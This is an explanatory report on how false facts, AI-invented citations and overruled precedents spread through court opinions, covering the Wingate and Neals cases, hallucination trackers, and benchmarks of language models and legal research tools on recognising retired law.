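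Other courts kept repeating the phrase. Ellman and Ellman found it in about 90 judicial opinions, and Adam Liptak's 2017 *New York Times* column *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court's Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders* put the number of lower-court opinions at more than 100. The correction spread informally. For example, the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *The problems with the Supreme Court's influential remark on sex offender recidivism* (2017) recommended Liptak's column to lawyers whose opponents cite the phrase.

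At least one appeals court took the newer evidence into account. In *Does #1–5 v. Snyder* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Michigan could not apply its harsher registration rules to people whose crimes predated those rules. It noted that recent studies had cast significant doubt on the claims about reoffending in *Smith*. *Smith* is still good law, but the court could rule this way because the plaintiffs had put the studies into the trial record and because Michigan's law was stricter than Alaska's.

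### When courts treat a fact as precedent

Larsen's *Factual Precedents* (2013) describes lower courts that cite Supreme Court opinions to prove facts as well as law. For instance, some courts cited one to establish that carpal tunnel syndrome often goes away without surgery, when they could have asked for medical evidence.

Larsen argues that factual statements in Supreme Court opinions should have no authority of their own, apart from the legal conclusion they originally supported. The Court isn't set up to find facts, and facts change. Readers also can't tell whether the justices debated a statement carefully or took it from a brief without much thought, as they seem to have done in *McKune*.

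Appeals judges Frank Easterbrook and Richard Posner disagreed about whether lower courts can reject the Supreme Court's factual findings in a 2014 case on Wisconsin's photo ID requirement for voters. The Supreme Court had earlier upheld a similar Indiana law, partly because it thought such laws increase public confidence in elections. The trial judge in Wisconsin heard evidence and found that they don't. As Jotwell recounts, Easterbrook wrote that lower courts must accept the Supreme Court's findings on "legislative fact", meaning general facts about the world rather than facts about the parties. Posner answered that this "conjures up a fact-free cocoon" and asked what good it does the Court to build new decisions on its mistakes.

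Easterbrook wanted consistency because photo ID laws either promote confidence or they don't, and he thought it would be odd for the same kind of law to be valid in Indiana and invalid in Wisconsin because two trial judges heard different experts. That is a serious reason to let the Supreme Court settle a factual question for everyone. But it works only if someone can reopen the question when better evidence arrives, and under Easterbrook's rule only the Supreme Court could do so. The rule in *Agostini*, which reserves overruling to the Supreme Court, would then apply to factual claims as well as rules of law.

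Courts now have more reason to rely on each other's factual claims. In 2022 the Supreme Court told lower courts to judge gun laws by whether they fit the country's historical tradition. *Is History Precedent?* (Larsen, 2026) found that judges overwhelmed by this task have been citing older opinions as proof of historical facts. If one judge misreads a colonial statute, later judges who cite that opinion without checking the statute will repeat the error.

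### Why citators miss false facts

Citators label only legal treatment, so an opinion that quotes "frightening and high" with approval gets a positive or neutral label. Under Broughman and Widiss's formula for net citations, each repetition of the error would add one to the total for *Smith*. The article that exposed the error could not change the label. Citators also don't check whether a magazine article supports a government manual, so they missed the weakest links in the chain.

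Even a perfect citator would not put a red flag on *Smith*, because its holding still binds lower courts. In *Toyota v. Williams*, one of the disability decisions that Congress overrode in 2008, the Supreme Court discussed how carpal tunnel syndrome progresses. A warning on *Toyota* means that its definition of disability is out of date, but does not indicate whether its medical claims were right.

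A citator's publisher could add a separate symbol for disputed facts. It would then have to decide which facts are in dispute and whose evidence counts, and courts have given publishers no authority to do that. But when editors mark a case as overruled, they can point to the later opinion that overruled it.

### The nonexistent case in Judge Wingate's orders

An invented case should be much easier to catch than a false fact, because anyone who looks up the citation will find either nothing or a different case. But someone has to look it up, and the court has to act on the result.

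In June 2025 a group of teachers, students, parents and organizations sued to block a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and colleges. Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge, issued a temporary restraining order on July 20. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and two defendants who had not been sued. The order also quoted phrases that do not appear in the law and cited declarations from four people who may not exist.

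The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The next day, the court took the order off the docket (the public list of filings in a case) and posted a corrected version dated July 20. Mississippi Today, a news site, noticed that the corrected order still cited a 1974 appeals decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, printed the full citation on July 30 and noted that no such case appeared to exist.

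The state asked the court to keep both versions on the docket so that an appeals court could compare them. Wingate refused on August 1. According to Mealey's *Judge Won't Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors* (2025), he reasoned that courts need not preserve an opinion they have corrected. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he attributed the problems to clerical errors.

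Wingate gave an explanation only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for one. In a letter of October 21, 2025, Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that chambers had mistakenly posted an early draft before the usual review. That accounts for the first order, but Wingate did not mention *Cousins* or explain why the replacement order still cited it.

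Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order against the law, and the state appealed. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a Fifth Circuit judge asked at oral argument whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Robinson (2026) lists the majority's reasons in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*: the fabrications in the first order, the nonexistent case in the second, and what the majority considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which stated the result. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.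 The case involved so many errors that nobody can tell what the court would have done about *Cousins* alone.

The state reported the first set of errors in two days, but the appeals court didn't rule until 15 months after the first press reports about *Cousins*. The opposing lawyers had an obvious reason to complain about plaintiffs who weren't in the case. One bad citation in an order that had already been corrected probably seemed less urgent.

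### Other errors in New Jersey and Georgia

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had a similar problem in the same month. On June 30, 2025, his court issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. In a July 22 letter summarized in Grassley (2025), the company's lawyers pointed out that the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they had not made, included quotations that do not appear in the decisions it cited, and said some courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. Neals had the opinion removed the next day and issued a new one on August 19.

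Neals (2025) told the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the policies of both Neals's chambers and the school. Here too, chambers had posted an early draft before anyone checked its citations.

Grassley complained that the new opinion didn't mention the old one. Neals pointed to footnote 13, where the court acknowledges that it "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it. But the footnote doesn't explain what was wrong with the draft or mention that AI had played a part, so someone who had already relied on one of the false quotations would not learn from it that there was anything to correct.

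In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that she had never been properly notified of it. The court refused. Its order, which her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted, relied on two cases that do not exist. She pointed this out on appeal, but the lawyer's reply brief did not address the problem and cited more cases that were invented or irrelevant. On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

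American trial judges often save time by asking the winning side to draft an order. If the judge signs it without checking the citations, an invented case from one side's argument becomes part of the court's reasoning. In one case, an appeals court suspected that the lawyer who drafted such an order had used AI but couldn't be certain. Signing an unchecked order would be just as risky if a person had made up the cases.

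### Removing the text or marking it

Wingate and Neals gave almost the same reason for taking down their first opinions. They did not want anyone, especially people without a lawyer, to cite a flawed draft in a later case. The worry is sensible because courts keep citing overridden precedents for a long time when nobody has clearly marked them.

But removal also makes it harder to find out what went wrong. Robinson reports that the Fifth Circuit called itself "grateful" and "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of Wingate's original order to a later motion. The defendants in New Jersey had also attached the withdrawn opinion to their letter. Both clerks' offices kept copies under their retention rules, though the public can't easily read them. Neither judge mentioned copies that legal databases or news sites might have made before the removal. Public access depended on what a party had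 chosen to attach, much as Judge Thomas had complained in 2007 that the survival of a vacated opinion depended on the printer's schedule.

Keeping the original on the docket with a prominent notice would have met both needs. The notice could have listed each false statement so that anyone who had used the opinion could check whether their work depended on one.

Removing an invented source is also not enough if the claims that rested on it stay. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases had supported. The federal trial court held in December 2025 that this did not correct the filing and called it a coverup. A statement of law may still be right even if its source is fake, but someone has to find a real source for it.

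Both judges have since changed how their chambers work. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft and attaches a Westlaw printout of each cited case, which should stop another invented case like *Cousins*. These checks would not have stopped the 80% figure, because a clerk who printed out *McKune* would have found that the case exists and contains exactly the words that *Smith* quoted.

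Robinson, Arrington and the two judges do not trace any of these invented citations into another court's opinion or a research database, but none of them set out to look, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The clearest repetitions in these cases each happened within a single lawsuit. Wingate's second order kept a citation from the first draft, and the Georgia trial court adopted citations from a lawyer. A program that searched for further copies by counting mentions would wrongly treat articles explaining that *Cousins* doesn't exist as support for the citation.

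### How many cases are on record

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI-invented material. The list had about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 on November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

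Charlotin's count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and thinks there are not that many cases overall. The decline may be real, but it is probably smaller than it looks, because the recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. Between October 12 and November 23 the total grew by 150, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier periods.

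Very few of the entries concern judges. Vaquill counted the 1,492 American entries in October 2026:

| Who relied on the invented material | American entries |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers, including entries that also name someone else | 587 |
| Neither (judges, experts, prosecutors and others) | About 20 |

The exact number of judges is unclear because the last group also includes other people, and an entry naming both a lawyer and a judge counts under lawyers. Even if everyone in the last group were a judge, judges would account for only 1.3% of the American entries.

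This share depends on which errors courts write about, so it doesn't show whether judges are more careful than lawyers. Charlotin includes a decision only if a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and generally only if it found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. A judge can point out a lawyer's fake citation in the next order, but a judge's own fake citation gets discussed only if that judge admits it or a higher court writes about it. Neals's new opinion did not mention AI, and the public knows about the intern's use of ChatGPT because a senator asked, so on a strict reading of these criteria the opinion wouldn't qualify.

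Other lists use different criteria. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by including suspected cases as well as those a court had confirmed. Adding totals from different trackers would mix confirmed cases with suspected ones and count some cases twice.

### How common undetected errors are

These histories include only errors that somebody caught. If people catch a share *p* of all errors and *d* errors are on record, the real total is *d*/*p*, but case histories give no way to estimate *p*. Twenty known errors in judges' orders would mean 40 in all if lawyers catch half, and 2,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

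The cases in Mississippi, New Jersey and Georgia suggest that errors are often detected when the losing side has a lawyer or at least a strong reason to check, since the losing side reported the errors in all three. Detection is probably much rarer when the losing side has no lawyer, or when the false citation supports a point that nobody disputes. The reoffending figure in *McKune* looked like background information from an official source, which may be why it lasted so long.

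The detection times are misleading too. The errors were found in two days in Mississippi and 22 in New Jersey, while the reoffending rate took 13 years. AI tools that can invent a convincing case have been in wide use only since late 2022, so the AI-invented citations known so far are bound to be ones that people found in far less than 13 years.

Researchers could measure the rate of invented citations by drawing a random sample of judicial opinions and looking up every case they cite. Software can do most of the lookups, but a person would need to check the citations it can't find, because many will be typing errors. Measuring the rate of false facts would take far more work. The Ellmans had to trace a single number through two Supreme Court opinions, a government manual and a magazine, and a typical opinion contains dozens of factual claims.

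## Tests of whether language models recognise retired law

If language models could do the reading, looking up every citation and factual claim in a large sample of opinions would cost far less, and the models could also take over much of the work of citator editors. Researchers have tested models on three tasks: finding the case that an opinion overrules, labeling how one case treats another, and recognizing, without being given any documents, that a rule is no longer good law. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. Most published scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what current models can do.

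### Finding the overruled case in an opinion

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases. Each pair contained a decision and an earlier case that a majority of the Court expressly overruled in that decision. The models received the full text of the overruling decision, including any concurrences and dissents. Half of these texts were longer than about 17,600 words.

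For each pair, the researchers asked three questions. The open question was which case or cases the decision had overruled. The true-or-false question was whether the decision had overruled the older case. The reversed question was whether the older case had overruled the newer one, which is impossible. Models could also answer "unknown" to the last two.

| Model | Open question | True-or-false question | Reversed question |
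|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some wrong answers to the open question were incomplete. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier cases, but one answer included only one of them. Other wrong answers gave a case that the opinion only discussed or never mentioned.

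Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the open question correctly for 173 pairs but the true-or-false question for only 100, even though the true-or-false question should be easier because it supplies the name of the overruled case. So for at least 73 pairs, the model could name the overruled case but did not confirm the overruling when given the name. Poor reading can't explain those failures. The model answered "unknown" for 131 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its threshold of certainty for answering "true" was too high. A low score on one form of a question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

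GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. In a citator, wrong denials would be more dangerous than "unknown" answers because they leave overruled cases unflagged, whereas an editor can look into an "unknown".

Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the reversed question that models rely on shallow logic, since they rejected impossible overrulings easily but had trouble confirming real ones. The test can't establish much about legal understanding, because a program that only compared the dates of the two cases would get a perfect score on both the true-or-false and the reversed question. Including later decisions that discussed an older case but left it standing would have made the test harder to pass by comparing dates. Without such decisions, the test also doesn't measure how often a model reports an overruling that never happened.

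GPT-5 did much better on recent decisions than on older ones. It answered the open question correctly for 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of the earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The earliest group has just 17 pairs, so the gap between the two models there is five pairs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to old-fashioned legal language and to training text that is mostly modern. Memory may also contribute, because the question names the overruling decision and a model may have read about a famous modern overruling many times in training. At least one wrong answer can't have come from the supplied text, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a 1925 case when asked about a 1914 opinion. Replacing the case names with invented ones would show how much of the score depends on reading.

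*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search system for lawyers who represent people too poor to hire their own. Its designers decided against searching all case law because the results could include cases that were no longer good law, and they considered automatically detecting such cases an unsolved problem. The system instead searches earlier briefs and office documents, including colleagues' alerts about overturned cases.

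### Labeling how one case treats another

Citators also have to label treatment milder than an express overruling. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested models on this task using the annotations from Hellyer's audit of commercial citators. They dropped the relationships on which reasonable experts might disagree and those for which they couldn't get the later opinion, leaving 239.

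The models chose either from 16 detailed labels or from five broad ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label Hellyer had found acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with the broad labels, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini did best with the detailed ones, at 67.7%.

The broad score is less impressive than it looks, because "limited or distinguished" was a correct label for 156 of the 239 relationships. A program that always gave this label would score 65%. The rarer labels matter more to a lawyer. Thirty relationships belonged to the "invalidated" group, which covers overruled and reversed cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 21 of these, a recall of 0.70. With only 30 examples, its true recall could plausibly be between about 50% and 85%.

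For this group, 21 of the model's 25 warnings were right, a precision of 0.84. The sample also contained ten relationships that a commercial citator had marked as negative and Hellyer had corrected to neutral. The model recognized five of these.

Demir and Canbaz argue that accuracy is a poor measure because it counts every mistake equally. They ranked the broad labels from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measured how far each answer was from the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by about 0.4 points on average. This measure separates trivial mistakes from serious ones better than accuracy does, but it still gives some very different errors the same score. Labelling an overruled case as merely distinguished is a two-point error, and so is exaggerating a note about conflicting authorities into criticism, although the second mistake would only make a lawyer read more carefully.

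Some of the model's disagreements with the answer key were reasonable. One court said an earlier bankruptcy rule led to unfair results and refused to follow it. The model labeled this criticism, and the key labeled it a refusal to follow. Other answers were plainly wrong. In a case citing *Kail v. Heckler*, the court rejected one side's overly broad reading of *Kail*, but the model concluded that the court had limited *Kail* itself.

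These results are not directly comparable with Hellyer's error rates for the commercial services, which were about a third for the two best. Those rates count negative treatment that a service failed to list at all, whereas the models were given the two cases to compare. The paper is also inconsistent about what the models read. According to its description of the prompts, they received only the paragraphs discussing the older case, but according to its section on limitations, they received the whole opinion. The first setup would be much easier, because finding the right passage is a large part of the task.

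In some of the opinions, the decisive information was in a footnote, as when a court overruled *Mulhall*. A model that is given only the paragraph around a citation could miss it.

### The Free Law Project's open citator

The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case database CourtListener, wants to use models to build a citator that anyone can use and inspect. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes a 2025 comparison of models from seven developers. The test set had about 1,000 records, including 149 Supreme Court decisions that the Court had overruled. A program located each mention of the older case in the later opinion, including short forms such as "the *Miranda* case". It then gave the model the six sentences before and after the mention, labelled as part of a majority opinion, a concurrence or a dissent.

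Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90%, and Mistral Large was the only one with precision above 80%. Gao puts more weight on recall because missing an overruled precedent can have serious consequences.

False warnings would be a bigger problem in practice than in this test, where about 15% of the records were overrulings. A model that found 90% of the 149 overrulings, and was right in three quarters of its warnings, would issue about 45 false warnings on the other 850 or so records, a rate of roughly 5%. Supreme Court opinions in the project's later work contain about 42 citations each. With a 5% false-warning rate, the model would wrongly report about two overrulings per opinion, and most opinions overrule nothing. A usable citator would need a person or another program to check each warning before displaying it.

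To test such systems, the project asked volunteers to read opinions and record any negative treatment they found. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) reports that by September 2025 they had worked through more than 180 Supreme Court cases and over 7,600 citations, and close to 4,000 citations had a final label. At least two people review each citation, and a third resolves any disagreement. Citations are labelled "ambiguous" if the experts can't agree and "unverifiable" if the model's answer is uncertain or lacks solid evidence.

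Because the volunteers start from the opinions themselves, they can also find warnings that every commercial service missed, which Hellyer's audit could not.

In *Our 2025 Director's Letter*, Free Law Project said it planned to launch its citator in 2026. On November 17 of that year, Hicks (2026) wrote in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the project was still building the citator and testing it against the volunteers' labels. In the meantime, the project tells people to use a commercial citator to check whether a case is still good law.

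In *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, Ambrogi (2026) describes Filevine's AI citator, which lets a lawyer highlight a passage in an opinion and ask whether later courts have undercut it. This would help with opinions that are still good law on only some points. Filevine's chief executive said the product performs at least as well as the leading citators, a claim independent researchers could check with a benchmark like the Free Law Project's.

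### Knowing that a rule is gone without reading the case

Most people who ask a chatbot about the law don't supply a court opinion. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) came closer to this situation by testing models on legal claims in everyday language that don't name a case. A claim based on *Jackson*, for example, might be that police can't get a valid waiver from a defendant who has already asked a judge for a lawyer. The model had to decide whether Supreme Court decisions supported the claim, refuted it, or had once supported it and were later overruled. It also had to pick the relevant cases from a list of 3,299.

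Putta and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 500 claims. It gave the right verdict for 60.0% of them from memory and 57.4% when it could search the web. Its choice of supporting cases also got slightly worse with search. They explain that the searches brought up loosely related cases and some that were not on the list.

The difference in verdicts is 13 claims, which may be chance. Both scores are also close to the 56% a program would get by answering "supported" every time, because 280 of the 500 claims were supported. The result is a good reason not to assume that web access fixes outdated answers, but weak evidence that it makes them worse.

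The published accuracy shows even less about retired law, because it combines all three labels and only 43 of the test claims were labelled "overruled". A model could get all 43 wrong and still score 91%.

The way the researchers chose the "overruled" claims is also a problem. A model wrote claims from expert summaries of Supreme Court cases, and software paired similar claims from different cases. A second model found 1,946 contradictions among these pairs. It was then shown the dates of the two cases and judged whether the newer one had overruled the older. As a final check, the researchers looked up the outcome of the newer case and accepted the label if that outcome was something like "reversed" or "remanded".

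Those outcomes concern the lower court's judgment, so they don't show whether the Supreme Court overruled one of its own precedents. In *Riley v. California*, the Court reversed a state court's judgment and narrowed an older rule about searches but overruled nothing, so a mistaken "overruled" label based on *Riley* would pass a check for reversals. In *Rodriguez de Quijas*, the Court overruled *Wilko* but upheld the lower court's judgment, so the same check would reject a correct label. The evidence for an overruling therefore comes almost entirely from the model's reading of two short summaries.

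Human reviewers corrected some of this in the test set. They accepted 44 of 59 "overruled" claims, or about 75%, compared with roughly 90% of the others. They could also reject a claim for being unclear, so the rejection rate is not the rate of wrong labels. An attorney later found no factual problems in a sample of 50 claims, but a random sample of that size would include only about four "overruled" ones. Reviewers did not check the 457 "overruled" claims in the training set, so developers who train a model on them may teach it some overrulings that never happened.

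The benchmark also can't label a precedent that Congress has overridden. A claim based on the *Sutton* test for disability could therefore count as "supported", and a model that correctly applied the 2008 amendments would lose a point. Combining a list of official overrulings, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, with Christiansen and Eskridge's list of overrides would give a much more reliable answer key.

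According to Hicks, the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs in 2026 and found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on American decisions that courts had set aside. The models could search CourtListener in part of the test. Hicks doesn't say how often the models made this mistake.

### A preference for newer law

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found language models applying new law to cases that old law still governed, rather than the outdated rules one might expect from models trained on old text. They studied Chinese civil cases from around 2021, when China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes. A court deciding a case in 2023 must often still apply the old law because the events took place before the Code. For instance, the old law may govern a guarantee signed in 2016.

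The researchers collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them applying the old statutes and half the new Code. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims and asked which laws applied. The court's own citations served as the answer key. The score for each case was

score = laws listed in the correct version / all laws listed by the court or the model.

Suppose the court cited the old contract law and the old property law, and the model listed the old contract law and the Code's property rules. The model would score 0.5.

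All nine models in the main test scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Between 69% and 94% of their errors came from applying the new Code where the old law governed.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a separate quiz, the models correctly identified whether the text of a provision came from the Code or an older statute 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about when each law applies. Both quizzes offered two answers, so guessing would give 50%. Even so, the results suggest that a model can identify the old rule and the date it expired and still apply the wrong rule to a real dispute.

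Reminding the models to consider when the events happened and whether the new law was retroactive raised their scores on old-law cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.14 to 0.47 and GPT-5.4's from 0.24 to 0.42, both at high reasoning effort. Because the researchers tested the reminder only on old-law cases, it may have made the models choose more carefully, or it may have just made them favor old law more often. Testing the same reminder on new-law cases would show which explanation is right.

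Huang and colleagues also tested newer models, without the reminder. The table shows each of the three newest models at the reasoning setting where it did best on old-law cases, next to earlier models' results from the main test.

| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
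| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The newer models apply old law much more often when it governs, although they still do far better on new-law cases. Part of the gain may reflect a weaker preference for new law rather than better judgment, since Claude Opus also lost ten points on new-law cases between versions 4.6 and 5.5. But it still improved overall, as its average across old-law and new-law cases rose from 0.42 to 0.52. More reasoning did not reliably help, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 on old-law cases at medium effort but 0.33 at maximum effort.

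The Civil Code was a famous reform, and models may not favor a minor amendment in the same way. The results also come from one country's statutes, so they don't show how models handle American precedents. They do show why a test of retired law needs cases in which the older rule still applies. A model that always preferred the newest source would do very well on a test in which the older rule was always outdated, but it would give the wrong answer to a client whose case depends on the law of 2016. A search filter that selects the law in force on a given date would not help until someone had worked out which date applies.

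### Recognizing a replaced document when the record has gaps

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built this kind of control into a test of four recent models. They used technical standards for the internet, whose publisher keeps an index of which document replaced which. Each model had to check an answer that cited one document. It was shown the question, which had a date, and the titles, dates and summaries of an older and a newer document. Some answers were wrong because they cited a document that had been replaced before the date in the question. The correct answers either cited the same document for a date before its replacement or cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

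The models accepted nearly all the answers that cited a document before it was replaced, so they were taking dates into account. They sometimes mistook an update for a replacement, but only when the two documents had nearly identical titles.

The researchers then gave the models a line from a record of which documents had been replaced, similar to a citator that a lawyer might consult. With a correct record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers also deleted the replacement from the record, so it listed the old document as still in force.

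| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models still had both texts, but most now missed replacements that they could recognize without the record. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma again recognized most of these replacements, but the false alarms about updates also returned.

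Commercial citators have the same kind of gap until they flag an override. A model that checks a brief against a citator could therefore approve an overridden case, even if it would have noticed the conflict by reading the case alongside the new statute. However, Shah and colleagues supplied both documents, and internet standards are simpler than law. A legal checker would first have to find the statute, a step that judges and citators have often missed.

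## Flagging and filtering bad sources at retrieval

The closest AI counterpart to a lawyer with a citator is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for a language model before the model answers. Removing the wrong versions of a law before the search is effective if the system has the relevant date. Researchers have tested warning labels much less, with mixed results.

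### Where a system can stop a bad source

Suppose a user asks when the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws. The standard comes from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). A typical system converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for stored passages with similar embeddings. It may reorder the best matches before adding them to the model's prompt. The model then drafts an answer, and some systems add or check the citations afterwards.

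*Casey* and the many opinions that applied it match this question very closely, so a search by similarity alone will probably find them. The system has four chances to deal with them:

| Stage | What the system can do about *Casey* | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting documents to search | Exclude it | A question about the law in 2015 needs it |
| Ordering the results | Rank it below *Dobbs* | The model may still rely on it |
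| Writing the prompt | Label it "overruled in 2022" | The model may ignore the label, and opinions that rely on *Casey* may have none |
| Checking the draft | Look up every cited case and revise the answer | The software may delete the citation and keep the claim |

### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

Legal publishers promoted retrieval as a way to stop AI from inventing law, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three retrieval-based legal research tools on 202 publicly preregistered questions. Seventy concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law over time, such as overturned cases. The rest covered general legal research, asked for simple facts about cases, or contained false premises.

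The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source, even a real case, that did not support the answer. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
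| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents. The questions were deliberately hard, so these are not error rates for everyday use.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of the hallucinations. Depending on the product, 23% to 38% of them involved an authority that did not apply, or roughly 6% to 8% of all questions. These included cases from the wrong court or jurisdiction as well as overruled cases, so the share due to retired law must be smaller.

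In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI presented the undue burden standard as current law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that had a positive Shepard's symbol and had not been overturned. But the passage it relied on described *Casey*, which had been overruled. Excluding every red-flagged case would not have prevented this error. The system would also have needed a warning about cases that depend on an overruled one.

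In other answers, the cited document contained the correction. Ask Practical Law AI also gave the undue burden standard as current, citing three articles that discussed the overruling, one of them in its title. Lexis+ AI described the California vehicle search rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled it. The products showed which documents they had found but not which passages the model received, so the model may have failed to use the correction or never received it.

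Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. One answer described an exception to a rule about courts of equity. The wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri opinion that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues, who had no access to the software, suspect that it wrote the answer first and then suppressed citations to red-flagged cases. If they are right, the error was the same as in the Oregon filing, where lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law. The missing citation also made the error harder to find, because a reader could have looked up a cited case.

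The products did catch some changes in the law. When given a question based on an outdated reading of a filing deadline under the False Claims Act, Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistake and cited the amended statute.

These results are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study, published in April 2025, does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released that January, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August. Both publishers disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower error rate. LLRX also describes *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but included false quotations and misleading arguments. The case shows that newer products haven't eliminated these errors, though one brief can't establish how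 often they occur.

### Filtering by the date of the facts

A statute is easier to filter than a precedent because each version has a start date and usually an end date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests whether using these dates helps models answer questions about German law. In one question, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on March 3, 2017, although a judge is available to authorize it. At that time the officer needed the judge's order. An exception for such traffic offenses took effect on August 24, 2017, so applying the current statute gives the wrong answer.

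A language model wrote the test's 312 questions, and legal reviewers checked them. For 115 questions, the correct answer depended on an amendment too recent for the tested models to have learned in training. The other 197 required an older version of the law, and 84 of those involved several provisions.

Five models were tested in four settings, though none answered every question. In the first setting, the models relied on memory. In the second, they could use web search. In the other two, software found the date in the question and discarded every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The system then searched the remaining provisions by similarity in one setting, and the model picked from the statute's table of contents in the other. The table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome, excluding questions that needed several provisions.

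| Questions | Model | Memory | Web search | Date filter and similarity | Date filter and table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
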